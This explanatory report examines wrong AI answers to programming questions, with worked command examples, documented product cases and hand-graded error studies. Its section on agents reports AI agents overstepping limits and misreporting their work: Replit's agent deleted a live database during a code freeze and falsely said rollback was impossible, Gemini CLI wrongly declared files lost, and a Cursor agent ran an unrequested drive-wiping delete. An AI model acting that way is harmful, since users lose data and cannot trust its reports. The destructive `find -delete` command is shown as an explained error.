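# Plausible but Wrong: Errors in AI Answers to Programming Questions and What They Cost Developers

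## What a plausible wrong answer looks like

Programmers take many everyday questions to chatbots and coding assistants, such as how to sort a file, which library reads a spreadsheet, or why a query returns nothing. The large language models behind these tools reply in fluent prose with code ready to paste. Some of the replies are plausible wrong answers. They read as competent and fit the question, but they make false claims, or their code fails to run or does something other than what the user asked for.

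Researchers usually call a plausible wrong answer a hallucination. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 60 papers, defines a hallucination as output that is correct in form and plausible, but factually incorrect, impossible to run, or at odds with what the user meant. The review also lists telling hallucinations apart from ordinary mistakes as an unsolved problem, since both produce incorrect output. The term "plausible wrong answer" doesn't require that distinction. It covers a command with a made-up option as well as a command in which every word is real but the result is wrong.

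### The names that code depends on

A command is a line of text typed into a terminal window to run a program. The first word names the program and the rest specifies what it should work on. For example, `cp notes.txt backup/` runs the copying program `cp` on the file `notes.txt`. A flag is an option added to a command to change what it does. Flags usually start with hyphens, and many have a long form and a short one, such as `--dry-run` and `-n` in the copying program `rsync`. Each program's developers choose their own flags, so `-n` means three different things in `rsync`, `cp` and the sorting program `sort`.

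Programs also use libraries, which are collections of code that other people wrote. A library's API is the set of functions and parameters through which a program uses it (online services have APIs too). A package is a bundle of reusable code that a developer installs by name from a registry, a public store of packages such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The installer fetches whatever the registry holds under the name the developer types.

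An invented name is a command, flag, function, package or product feature that a model presents as real but that does not exist. Names like these have to be exactly right, because a computer can't work out which one was meant the way a person can find a book from a slightly wrong title.

### How a model composes an answer

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes what is likely to come next, given the question and the answer so far. Those likelihoods come from training, which Gao and colleagues describe in three stages. The model first processes a very large body of unlabelled text, then example instructions paired with answers, and then human judgements of its own replies.

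The model does not consult a manual during that process. If its training text covered a tool well, it is likely to produce the right flag. If the coverage was thin, it produces something that follows the general pattern of flags. Why models guess in such cases is the subject of separate research. Gao and colleagues expect more trouble with a company's private code, which may not have been in the model's training data. Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing was added to its training data.

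Some products give the model a search tool, which fetches documents before it answers, or an execution tool, which runs the code and returns the result. The model may not use these tools every time. A model with neither tool answers only from patterns learned in training.

### Three commands and their manuals

The three commands below do not come from recorded chats. They are short, and what each one does can be checked in the manuals. People have typed or wanted two of them without using AI.

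Suppose a user is about to copy a large folder and first wants to see where each file would go. A plausible answer is `cp --dry-run -av photos/ backup/`. The `--dry-run` flag exists in rsync, whose manual describes it as "perform a trial run with no changes made". But GNU `cp`, the common version on Linux, has no such flag. Arch Linux's *CP(1)*, the manual page for version 9.11 from July 2026, does not include it in the list of options. So `cp` prints an error about an unrecognized option and copies nothing.

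The guess is sensible, and people made it long before chatbots did. Avis (2003), in *Feature-beg*, asked GNU to add `--dry-run` to `cp`. Dan Jacobson asked again twelve years later, and Proulx (2015), in *cp --dry-run*, pointed to rsync, which could already do it. Gordon (2018), in *cp --dry-run*, closed the request as "wontfix", citing rsync and a colleague's doubt that a trial run could reliably predict a failure. GNU's *rejected feature requests* also refers users to rsync for two other flags they wanted for `cp`, one to resume an interrupted copy and one to limit its speed. The phrase "cp --dry-run" has therefore been on public web pages for years, in messages from people who wished the flag existed. Training on those pages could make a model more likely to produce the phrase even though the flag doesn't exist, but whether any given model was trained on them is unknown.

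The next user has a file of scores, one number per line, and wants them in order. The answer is `sort scores.txt`, which runs but puts 10 before 9. By default, `sort` compares text by the order of its characters, according to GNU's *sort*, the program's manual. The first character of 10 is 1, which comes before 9. GNU's *Version sort overview* shows the same effect in strings that start with a letter, where a120 comes before a13, and a13 before a2. The user needed `sort -n`, which compares by numerical value.

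The third request is to delete the temporary files, whose names end in .tmp, from a folder and its subfolders. The answer is `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'`, where the dot stands for the current folder. Each word in the command is correct, but because `-delete` comes before `-name`, it deletes everything in the current folder.

The reason is how `find` evaluates a command. It goes through the files one at a time, evaluating the terms from left to right for each file. Arch Linux's manual page *FIND(1)* distinguishes tests, which return true or false, from actions, which do something and then also return true or false. `find` joins adjacent terms with an implied "and", and it stops evaluating them as soon as the outcome is certain.

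The correct command, `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, tests the name first. For a file called report.docx, the test is false, which makes the whole "and" false, so `find` moves on to the next file without running `-delete`. The wrong command puts `-delete` first. `find` deletes report.docx, treats the successful deletion as true, and only then checks the name against the pattern, too late to prevent the deletion.

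The command also deletes folders. `find` can only delete empty folders, but `-delete` makes it process each folder's contents before the folder itself, so the folder is normally empty by then. `-delete` also turns off `find`'s usual printing of matched files, so the screen shows nothing.

GNU warns about this in its manual and advises users to test a command with the harmless action `-print` before they add `-delete`. FreeBSD, a separate operating system with its own `find`, added a similar warning to its manual in December 2023, saying that `-delete` "should almost always come last". Neither warning helps someone who reads only the command. In 2022 a user complained to the GNU developers that nobody would guess what such a line does, and bet that 90% of people would expect it to delete only the matching files. The figure wasn't measured, but it is easy to believe. Voelker (2022) replied,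 in *Docs for find -delete out of sync*, that a `find` command is "not a natural language" whose pieces one can exchange at will. In English, "delete the files named so-and-so" and "find the files named so-and-so and delete them" are the same request, so a reader who checks the command by reading it as English will think it is correct.

### Loud and silent failure

The `cp` command is a loud failure because it stops with a message, so the user knows something is wrong. The `sort` command is a silent failure, which means it runs without an error message but gives a wrong result or effect. The `find` command is a silent failure that also destroys data. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for actions by AI systems. An action can succeed, fail cleanly (it does not take effect and the system can recover), or fail silently (it takes effect in the wrong way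 with no signal).

Part of the signal is the exit status, a number that a command returns when it finishes. Zero means success and anything else means failure, and scripts use this number to decide whether to continue. The failed `cp` returns a nonzero status, but `sort` returns zero because it did what the command specified. `find` also returns zero if it deletes everything it tries to.

How long a silent failure stays hidden depends on the data. Plain `sort` correctly orders a list of numbers from 10 to 99, or from 1 to 9. A user who tries the command on a small sample may see nothing wrong, put it in a script, and get the first wrong ranking months later when somebody scores 100. The mistake is easy to fix if nobody has acted on the ranking yet, whereas the damage from the `find` command can only be repaired from a backup.

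Code that fails with a visible error mostly wastes developers' time. It can also do damage, because many scripts keep running after a line fails, and the line after a failed preview may well perform the real copy.

An invented short flag can fail silently, because the command may already use that letter for something else. In rsync, `-n` is short for `--dry-run`. An answer that carries this over to `cp` might suggest `cp -n -av photos/ backup/`. The command runs because `cp` has its own `-n`, which means "skip files that already exist at the destination", and it copies every other file. The `-v` makes `cp` print each file's name, so the user, who expected a preview, sees a list that looks just like one.

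The wording of an answer doesn't help the reader tell these cases apart. A chatbot might introduce the three commands like this: "To preview the copy without changing anything, run…", "To put the scores in order, run…", "To delete all .tmp files in this folder and its subfolders, run…". All three sentences are calm and specific, and each correctly restates the request but misdescribes what the command does. A confident tone doesn't help either, because, as Gao and colleagues note, high confidence in a model does not always indicate that the facts are right. A reader who looked up each flag in the manual would find within a minute that `cp` has no `--dry-run` option, but would not catch the other two commands, since they contain only real names.

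### Outdated, incomplete, or right for another version

The same answer can be right for one reader and wrong for another because they run different versions of a program. For example, `cp --no-clobber`, the long form of `cp -n`, used to return zero, for success, when it skipped a file that already existed. From version 9.2 of GNU coreutils, the package that includes `cp`, it returned a failure status. In GNU's *cp --no-clobber behavior has changed* (2023), a user asked whether this was deliberate, and Gentoo Linux developers had already run into the change in one of their build scripts. A later patch by Brady restored the old behaviour. The manual page for version 9.11 now marks `-n` as deprecated and offers both behaviours under separate names, `--update=none` and `--update=none-fail`.

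A model that describes the skip as a success is therefore right about versions before 9.2, wrong about 9.2, and right again about versions that include the patch. If its training cutoff fell shortly before the change, its answer became outdated the day 9.2 came out, even though all its sources had been accurate. An answer can also be too new for the installed software. rsync has had its `--info` flag since version 3.1.0, and according to its manual, an older copy on a server might reject the flag. An answer that uses it is correct for current versions, but the command can fail with an error because the server's copy is too old.

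An incomplete answer can cause harm even when every statement in it is correct. For example, `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` correctly deletes .tmp files from the current folder and all the folders inside it. But if the user meant only the top folder, the command also needs `-maxdepth 1`. Without it, the command can delete files the user wanted to keep.

Unlike these answers, `cp --dry-run` was never correct for any version, because GNU rejected the flag. The distinction affects error counts, since a grader who checks answers against today's documentation will mark an outdated answer as wrong even though it may still work for a user with last year's software.

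### Who runs the command

Chatbot users copy and run commands themselves, so if they doubt an answer, they can first check the manual or try the command on a spare folder. An agent, an AI system that runs commands and edits files itself, gives them no such chance unless its operators have set it to ask for approval first.

This is often an improvement for loud failures. An agent that runs `cp --dry-run` gets the error message as text, can switch to rsync, and may finish before the user notices the failure. But silent failures get worse. Althoubi points out that repair normally starts from an observed error, which a silent failure does not produce, so one early mistake can undermine every later step of a long unattended task. After the wrong `sort`, an agent would write its summary from the misordered list.

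Agents can also fail silently in a way that chatbot users rarely encounter. Some agents edit files by line number, for example by replacing lines 40 to 52. If someone has added a line near the top since the agent last read the file, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files, defining the correct result of each edit in advance. After a shift of a single line, edits by line number silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never changed the wrong code, provided the editing program rejected ambiguous matches. When they could not find their target, they failed without corrupting the file. Althoubi shifted the lines deliberately, so the 99.1% figure applies only once line numbers are out of date and doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

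## Documented cases: features, options and actions that were not real

### Services and features that did not exist

OpenCage sells a geocoding API, which converts place names to map coordinates and back. In January 2023, new customers began to answer "ChatGPT" when the company asked at sign-up how they had heard of it. OpenCage was delighted until it noticed that many of these customers, unlike other trial users, made a handful of requests on the free trial and then stopped. When the company asked some of them why, a few said it "didn't work".

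Most of them had wanted to locate a mobile phone from its number alone, OpenCage explained in a blog post that February. ChatGPT had recommended OpenCage for this and supplied Python code to paste. OpenCage had never offered the service and had no technical way to provide it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the prompt "reverse phone number lookup script" produced an explanation and a script that tried to connect to OpenCage's servers.

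The false claim was older than ChatGPT. OpenCage (2022) had already published a denial in April 2022, because YouTube tutorials were presenting a short Python script as a phone locator. The script used a library to turn the country calling code into a country name, so +91 became India, and sent the name to OpenCage, which correctly returned a point in the middle of India. The user saw 22.3511148, 78.6677428, which looks like one phone's position but is the same for every phone in the country. The failure was silent, and each component worked correctly. Locating a phone requires an app that runs on it and has permission to read its location.

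OpenCage had no doubt that ChatGPT had picked up the claim from the tutorials. That is likely, but the company couldn't see the training data. It also called the problem "several orders of magnitude bigger" than the one the videos had caused, but published no counts. It had more direct evidence of the extra support work, since people were writing in every day to ask why the lookup failed. The company wrote the post partly to have something to send them.

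Chatbots have continued to send people to organisations that can't help them. In October 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted Jason Koebler, a journalist at the technology news site 404 Media, who said ChatGPT had been telling people with ordinary tech support problems that they had discovered something newsworthy and that 404 Media could help. In both cases, an organisation that had no part in writing the answer had to correct it. The maintainers of the download tool curl face the same problem when people send them false, AI-written vulnerability reports.

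OpenCage could only deny that the supposed service existed, but Soundslice, a music website, was able to build the missing feature. Its scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, the site's founder, Holovaty (2025), describes finding uploaded screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, which the scanner didn't support. This is guitar music typed as plain text, with a row of hyphens for each string and numbers for the frets.

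The uploads puzzled Holovaty for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT and got instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it. Soundslice had no such feature. The company considered adding disclaimers, but instead it wrote a tablature importer and changed the text in its scanning system to direct people to it. The importer had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list of software he expected to write in 2025.

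404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* called this "gaslight driven development", after gaslighting, the practice of making people doubt what they know. The title's "Forcing" is a little strong, because the company had considered a disclaimer, though Holovaty did write of feeling pushed into adding the feature. Holovaty was glad to add a useful tool but uneasy about setting the company's priorities in response to misinformation.

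Holovaty thought this might be the first case of its kind. Niki soon reported another in *Gaslight-driven development*. The database company Instant had one function, `tx.update`, for both adding new records and changing existing ones. Language models kept writing `tx.create` to add records. That function didn't exist, so Instant added it to its API.

Niki makes a reasonable case for adopting the names that models invent. A model has processed a great many other APIs, so the name it produces is probably the one a newcomer would try first. Newcomers who guess wrong tend to blame themselves, read the documentation and fix their code, and the company may never hear about it. But the company can reproduce a model's wrong guess whenever it likes. Niki concedes that the argument is weaker for software that departs from convention on purpose, because the obvious name may mislead people about how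 the software works.

A company that adds an invented function must also decide what it should do. In many databases, creating a record fails if the record already exists, while updating it overwrites the old values. Adding `create` as a second name for `update` stops the error message, but some users may then overwrite data that they expected the function to protect. Niki's essay does not cover which behaviour Instant chose. GNU, by contrast, refused to add `--dry-run` to `cp`. Attackers can also make an invented name real by registering a package under a name that models tend to invent.

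### A format code that became valid

The University of Texas' *ChatGPT Writes PowerShell Scripts…Badly* describes a test from February 2023. The tester asked ChatGPT for a function in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering computers, to work out binary digits from a piece of text. The code looked reasonable but contained two errors.

The first error was a variable named `$input`. PowerShell reserves that name, so the text never reached the function, which did nothing and printed no error. The second error appeared only after the tester renamed the variable. The code used the format code "B" to write each number in binary, and PowerShell rejected it as invalid with an error message. A user who fixed the first problem and then saw that message might well have concluded that the fix had made things worse.

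"B" was a good guess. PowerShell formats numbers through .NET, a Microsoft software platform that uses single letters such as "D" for decimal, "X" for hexadecimal and "P" for percent, so "B" for binary fits the pattern. Microsoft's *Standard numeric format strings* now lists "B" as valid for whole numbers from .NET 8 onward, and gives 101010 as the result for 42. Any letter the installed version doesn't support causes an error when the program runs.

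Whether a PowerShell user can use "B" therefore depends on which .NET version PowerShell runs on. According to Microsoft's *Migrating from Windows PowerShell 5.1 to PowerShell 7*, PowerShell 7.4 uses .NET 8, while Windows PowerShell 5.1 uses .NET Framework 4.x. Microsoft announced the release of 7.4 on 16 November 2023, nine months after the test (*PowerShell 7.4 General Availability*, 2023). Both versions can be installed on the same computer. Going by the documentation, the same line would work in 7.4 and fail in 5.1, and the `$input` error would remain in both.

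A grader in February 2023 would rightly have marked "B" as an invented name, but a grader using PowerShell 7.4 would find nothing wrong with it, which is the reverse of what happens when an answer becomes outdated. ChatGPT could not have learned the code from .NET 8, which had not been released at the time of the test. People had the same idea, however. In *Support binary format specifier 'b' and 'B'*, the GitHub user RaphaelTetreault proposed the code to .NET's developers, arguing that the letter was free and that it would be more convenient than calling `Convert.ToString`, the function the tester had used to repair ChatGPT's script.

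The tester tried about half a dozen simple PowerShell requests, and only one result worked. If there were six requests, one success is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The tester also chose the requests, and the early-2023 version of ChatGPT has long since been replaced.

In an update, the tester repeated the original prompt and got a script with a different variable name but the same "B". When told about the error, ChatGPT produced a working version. The tester took this as proof that ChatGPT learns. The correction shows that it could use feedback within a conversation, but the new variable name is weaker evidence of learning, since chatbots normally vary their answers to the same prompt somewhat.

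### Agents that misreported the damage

Two incidents in July 2025 involved agents that gave their users a wrong account of the damage they had done.

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out AI coding tools, gave a task to Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works in a terminal window. He asked it to rename the folder it was running in and move the files from there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent found that it couldn't rename its own folder. It then ran `mkdir` to create the destination folder one level up and `move *` to send the files there, but couldn't find them afterwards. Its output included "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and "I have lost your data".

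Gupta's *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* proposes an explanation for the loss. In this account, `mkdir` failed without the agent detecting it. With no such folder, Windows would have renamed each file "anuraag_xyz project", and each would have overwritten the previous one until only one file was left.

Readers found faults with this explanation in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. One commenter pointed out that when someone moves several files to a name that doesn't exist, Windows stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Others found that the Microsoft documentation Gupta linked to as support doesn't mention the behaviour. If the theory were right, one file with the folder's name should also have survived, but the agent's own listing showed none. Gupta had acknowledged knowing almost nothing about how the Windows command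 works and writing the analysis with the help of AI.

The last comment in the discussion quotes a later message from Gupta on GitHub: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." The files were in the top folder of the drive and had not been overwritten. Gupta also apologised for the alarm and blamed the mistake on the agent's replies and the subsequent analysis by Gemini and Claude, Anthropic's model.

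The agent gave a plausible wrong answer, and the chatbots gave another that supported it. The agent had reported that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder. That was a reason to tell the user that the files might be elsewhere, but it announced that they were gone. The chatbots then explained how the files had been deleted, although they hadn't been. How the files got to the top of the drive is still unclear. One commenter had guessed that `mkdir` succeeded but the agent's commands ran from a different folder than it appeared, so "one level up" led somewhere unexpected, which would fit where Gupta found the files.

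The correction has spread less widely than the original story. In June 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, still described the files as permanently deleted. Its entry, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, links to the GitHub page where Gupta retracted that claim.

The other incident did destroy data, at least temporarily. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, but posted on 18 July that the agent had deleted the entire database. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent's output called the deletion a "catastrophic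 failure of judgment" and acknowledged an instruction to show all proposed changes first.

Replit has a rollback feature that returns an application to an earlier checkpoint. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible in this case because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin seems to have believed this at first, but LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* quotes his later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

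Replit's quick-start documentation already contained the answer to Lemkin's question. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes it as stating that a rollback also reverses "any database changes", whether a person or the AI made them. The false statement about recovery could easily have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believes nothing can be restored may start rebuilding from scratch or keep working in a way that makes recovery harder.

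Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database while working in development. He called this "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Replit's staff worked through the weekend on changes, including automatically separating development databases from production ones. The agent had already been given an instruction, so separating the databases is a better remedy than giving it another.

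Both agents gave long explanations of their actions, which the press quoted. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the disaster at 95 out of 100. It is unclear what these statements are evidence of. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter argued that asking a model why it did something only produces an imitation of how a person might answer. Another suggested testing this by giving a model a made-up record of its own actions and asking for its reasons, which the commenter expected it to supply. A third disagreed in part, because the model can read the session log, which may be very long or invisible to the user, and find the failed command faster than a person could. That seems right, and an agent's account can help locate a relevant line in the log. But in Gupta's case the account was wrong about the one fact that mattered, which could be checked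 by searching the drive.

Newer reports are similar. By July 2026, a user had posted *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* on the official forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The user had asked the agent to move a folder to another drive and had let it run commands without approval. The move succeeded. Without being asked, the agent then used the Windows command `rmdir /s /q` to delete the empty original. The command and both flags are real. The `/s` flag deletes a folder with everything in it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt.

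The agent passed the command to a second program inside quotation marks, and the folder's name needed its own set within those. According to the user, the nested quotation marks went wrong and left `rmdir /s /q C:\`, a command to delete the whole drive. The user put the loss at about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows. The user also reported that free space on the drive fell from 400 GB to 200 GB, but probably meant used space, since a deletion would make free space rise. Looking up the flags in a manual would not have caught this error, just as it would not have caught the one in the `find` command that deletes too much.

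On Google's developer forum, another user reported in *CRITICAL BUG* that Google's Antigravity agent had wiped a C: drive. In its message, the agent listed several ways to recover the files, including OneDrive copies and recovery software, and then called the damage "irreparable". Nobody independent appears to have checked either forum report. Gupta's retraction is a reason for some caution about reports of missing files, although a user is less likely to be mistaken about being forced to reinstall Windows.

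### How an error becomes a published case

OpenCage discovered its problem by asking new customers how they had found the company. Soundslice discovered its own because the founder read the error logs and users had uploaded screenshots of the chat. Lemkin was already posting about the project in public. Most wrong answers leave no such record. If a chatbot's `sort` command puts 10 before 9 in someone's private script, no company will notice a pattern, and the user may well miss the error too. Published cases therefore lean towards errors that were expensive or funny, or that affected a business that has a blog.

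These cases also don't show how often such errors occur. OpenCage knew that people were arriving with the wrong idea, but it could not know how many had asked ChatGPT for a phone locator, how many of those had got a correct answer, or how many had received the faulty script and given up before signing up. Complaints could have increased because the model got worse or because more people were using it.

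A single case can justify some decisions. One deletion was enough reason for Replit to keep its agent away from live databases, regardless of how likely another was. But someone choosing between two chatbots, or deciding how much of an answer to check, needs to know how often errors occur. Measuring that requires collecting a set of questions in advance and grading every answer, including those nobody would have complained about.

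## Answers graded by hand: the kinds of error and how common each was

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Purdue University put 517 programming questions to ChatGPT in 2023 and graded the answers sentence by sentence. They found something incorrect in 52% of the answers. That figure is now out of date because it describes GPT-3.5, the model that ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The graders also recorded what kind of mistake each answer contained, and that breakdown is less dated.

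### What the 52% counts

The questions came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. About a third were among the 10% with the most views (28,750 on average), a third had average view counts, and a third were among the 10% with the fewest (42 on average). Roughly half the questions dated from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The researchers also balanced the numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, the last being those in which someone asks why their code fails.

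The researchers pasted each question into a new chat and graded the first reply. Two graders compared it with the human answer that the asker had accepted on Stack Overflow, and also consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They often disagreed at first, scoring 0.45 on Fleiss's kappa for an early batch of 20 answers, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Over several rounds of discussion, they merged and redefined their categories until they scored 0.83 on a new batch. They then divided the remaining answers between them, so only one person labelled each. The labelling took about 216 hours.

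An answer passed only if none of its statements contained an error, so the 52% is the share of answers with at least one mistake, not the share of code that fails. An answer with a working function and one false remark about it counts the same as an answer that is entirely wrong, and Kabir and colleagues saw examples close to both extremes. Longer answers are also more likely to fail, because each extra sentence could contain an error. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 214 for the human ones. The audit judged ChatGPT's answers against the accepted human answers, so it has no human error rate to compare with ChatGPT's.

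### More misread questions than broken code

Of the incorrect answers, 54% contained a conceptual error, 36% a factual error, 28% a code error and 12% a terminology error. These add up to more than 100% because many answers had more than one kind of error. As shares of all 517 answers, the figures are about 28%, 19%, 15% and 6%. The 15% is the audit's closest figure to a rate of faulty code, but the rate among answers that contained code would be higher if some answers had none.

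Kabir and colleagues called an error "conceptual" when ChatGPT misunderstood the question. One person asked how public, private and protected access differ in Java. These settings control which parts of a program can use a piece of code. ChatGPT explained the general ideas behind such settings at length but never compared the three. Another person asked about a file upload area that didn't work on a web page. ChatGPT suggested checking file paths and finding the file on the computer, but the accepted answer was to add an identifier to the upload field in the page's HTML. Such advice can be true but useless, so checking each sentence against a manual would not reveal the problem.

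Factual errors included claims that a function solves a problem it doesn't solve, and links to pages that don't exist. Code errors were examples that failed to run or gave the wrong output. Terminology errors were smaller slips, such as labelling Python code as Perl.

Kabir and colleagues also sorted the code errors by type. Wrong logic made up 48%, wrong or invented functions and libraries 39%, incomplete code 11% and invalid syntax 2%. These are probably shares of the code errors found, since they add up to 100%. The paper's discussion treats them as shares of all code examples, which would mean that 48% of ChatGPT's code had faulty logic. That is hard to reconcile with code errors in only about 15% of answers, unless very few answers contained code.

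On either reading, syntax errors were rare. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found the same on a larger scale, with an average syntax error rate of about 2 per thousand across 105,958 code samples from 16 models. Wrong code from a chatbot therefore usually has valid syntax. One of ChatGPT's answers in the Purdue audit contained a loop that was meant to run while a number was both below 0 and above 10. No number meets that condition, so the loop never runs and the program prints no error. Another answer had a loop that kept decreasing a variable until the program divided by zero, which causes a visible error.

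### Popular questions, new questions and GPT-4

ChatGPT did better on questions that many people had viewed. It gave incorrect answers to 45% of the most popular questions, 54% of those with average view counts and 58% of the least popular. It also did better on older questions, answering 47% incorrectly for those posted before its release and 58% for later ones. Both differences were statistically significant. The error rate varied little by type of question, at 55% for debugging, 53% for how-to and 52% for conceptual questions, and those differences could easily be chance.

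Kabir and colleagues attribute both effects to training data, since the web has more text about popular and older subjects. That is plausible, but the comparison by age is a rough test of it, because the model's training cutoff fell some time before its release and some of the "old" questions also came after the cutoff. For other old questions, the training data may have included the accepted answer. Someone asking about an obscure library was less likely to get a correct answer than someone asking about a famous one, but even the most-viewed questions got a flawed answer nearly half the time.

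The mix of questions also limits how widely the 52% figure applies. A third of the sample came from the least-viewed tenth of Stack Overflow questions, and people often post on the site after a search has failed. Everyday requests to a chatbot were probably easier on average.

GPT-4 was already available to paying users, so the researchers tried it on 21 randomly chosen questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. It answered 6 correctly and 15 incorrectly. That 71% error rate applies only to questions GPT-3.5 had failed. If GPT-4 had answered all the other questions correctly, its error rate on the full set would have been about 37%. Because the test covered only 21 questions, the uncertainty around that minimum runs from roughly 25% to 46%. GPT-3.5 might also have got some of the six right on a second try, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the better model.

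### Similarity to a human answer as a substitute

*LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) also tested GPT-3.5 on Stack Overflow questions, along with LLaMA-2-7b, a small model from Meta that people can run on their own computers. The study measured how closely each answer matched the accepted one in wording and meaning, which is faster than marking each sentence true or false by hand. The researchers then read the answers with low similarity to see which topics caused trouble. GPT-3.5 came significantly closer to the human answers than LLaMA-2-7b did. Both models did well in most areas but had more difficulty with libraries and frameworks, the ready-made code that developers build applications on. This makes sense because code that uses them depends on many exact names, which change between versions.

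Similarity to the accepted answer is a weak measure of correctness, though. In the Purdue study, Kabir and colleagues judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be inconsistent with the accepted answer but only 52% to be incorrect, so at least 26% of all answers were correct but different from the accepted one. Almost half of the correct debugging answers reached the same result through different logic or a different library. A wrong answer can also be very similar to a correct one. The commands `sort scores.txt` and `sort -n scores.txt` are nearly identical, but only the second puts 9 before 10.

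### Later samples, up to 2026

Some later hand-graded samples cover newer models, but they consist of code written to a specification, not chat answers. The largest is in *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), whose current version includes DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Twelve people labelled 3,120 pieces of code from five models. Some of the tasks were short, self-contained exercises, and the others were functions from real Python and Java projects.

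DeepSeek-R1's code passed the tests 48% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 26% for CodeLlama-7B, a small model from Meta. These rates are low partly because the prompts described each function but left out the rest of its project, so the models had to guess the names of other functions the code depended on. An agent that can open the project's files is much more likely to write code that passes.

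The kinds of error also differed between models. Code that did something other than what the task described was the most common problem for four of the five models, but only the third most common for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 made the fewest errors overall, but a larger share of its errors involved libraries and projects than for any other model. This suggests that better reasoning reduces misreadings more than it fills gaps in knowledge, though DeepSeek-R1 is also far larger than the small models in the comparison, which may explain part of the difference.

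*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, August 2026) analysed a much bigger collection of 86,726 programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that either crashed or failed to compile (could not be translated into a form the computer can run). The researchers labelled 600 examples by hand and used these to choose and check a language model that labelled the full set. All seven models in the study made basic mistakes, such as using variables they had never declared, leaving out imports (the lines that load a library) and mixing up data types.

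Every program in that collection had already failed, so it can't show how often failures occur. Its models include GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-oss:120b, which are well behind the strongest models of 2026. Neither sample can be used to extend the Purdue figure into a trend, because they measure different tasks, leave out explanations, and don't include the best current models. They do show that the kinds of error found in 2023 persisted in models from 2025.

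### One wrong name, several labels

Liu and colleagues' classification, one of several, sorts these errors by whether the code conflicts with the user's request, with the rest of the code, or with knowledge about the world, including knowledge of libraries. An earlier version of their paper called these groups intent, context and knowledge, and some later work, including *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026), still uses those names. Of the 1,212 errors that the graders labelled, 39.6% conflicted with the request, 34.9% with knowledge and 25.5% with the rest of the code.

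Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, use a similar scheme but have a separate category for conflicts with the project the code is written for. They had six older models write functions for real Python projects. Of the errors, 43.5% were conflicts with the task, 31.9% were conflicts with public facts, such as how a library works, and 24.6% were conflicts with parts of the project, such as its functions, data files and settings.

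The 2025 review by Gao and colleagues combines earlier error classifications into three groups. Factuality covers false information about languages and libraries, faithfulness covers answers that depart from the request, and compatibility covers code that would work in a different environment.

Tian and colleagues classify errors by what happens when the code runs. Their categories are errors in handling data (such as asking for the tenth item in a list of five), in names, in the use of memory and other resources, and in logic. The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) sorts errors by stage. The code may fail to compile, fail while running, run but do the wrong thing, or work but have poor quality or security.

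An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how these schemes differ. A project contained a function called `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. The model PanGu-α, which hadn't seen the project, instead called `generate_default_schema()`, which didn't exist there. Zhang and colleagues class this as a conflict with the project. It would fit under knowledge in Liu and colleagues' scheme, compatibility in the 2025 review, naming in Tian and colleagues' scheme, and runtime failures in the survey. All of these labels are valid, but some describe the mistake's source and others its symptom.

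Symptoms are easier to record than causes, because a computer can run the code and save the error message. Graders have to infer causes, but these are more useful for choosing a remedy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a function that should compute XOR, an operation on two binary digits that returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The model's code returned 0 only when both digits were 1, which is wrong for two zeros but right for the other three possible pairs. The graders attributed the error to faulty knowledge of XOR. They acknowledged that the model might have had the right definition and made a mistake when turning it into code, but thought that less likely.

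Researchers can sometimes test a supposed cause. In a sample of 144 tasks, Liu and colleagues attributed nine faulty answers at least partly to missing knowledge, and seven of these involved errors about a library or project. When they added relevant project code to the prompts, only two answers still had such errors. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the attribution to missing knowledge was usually right.

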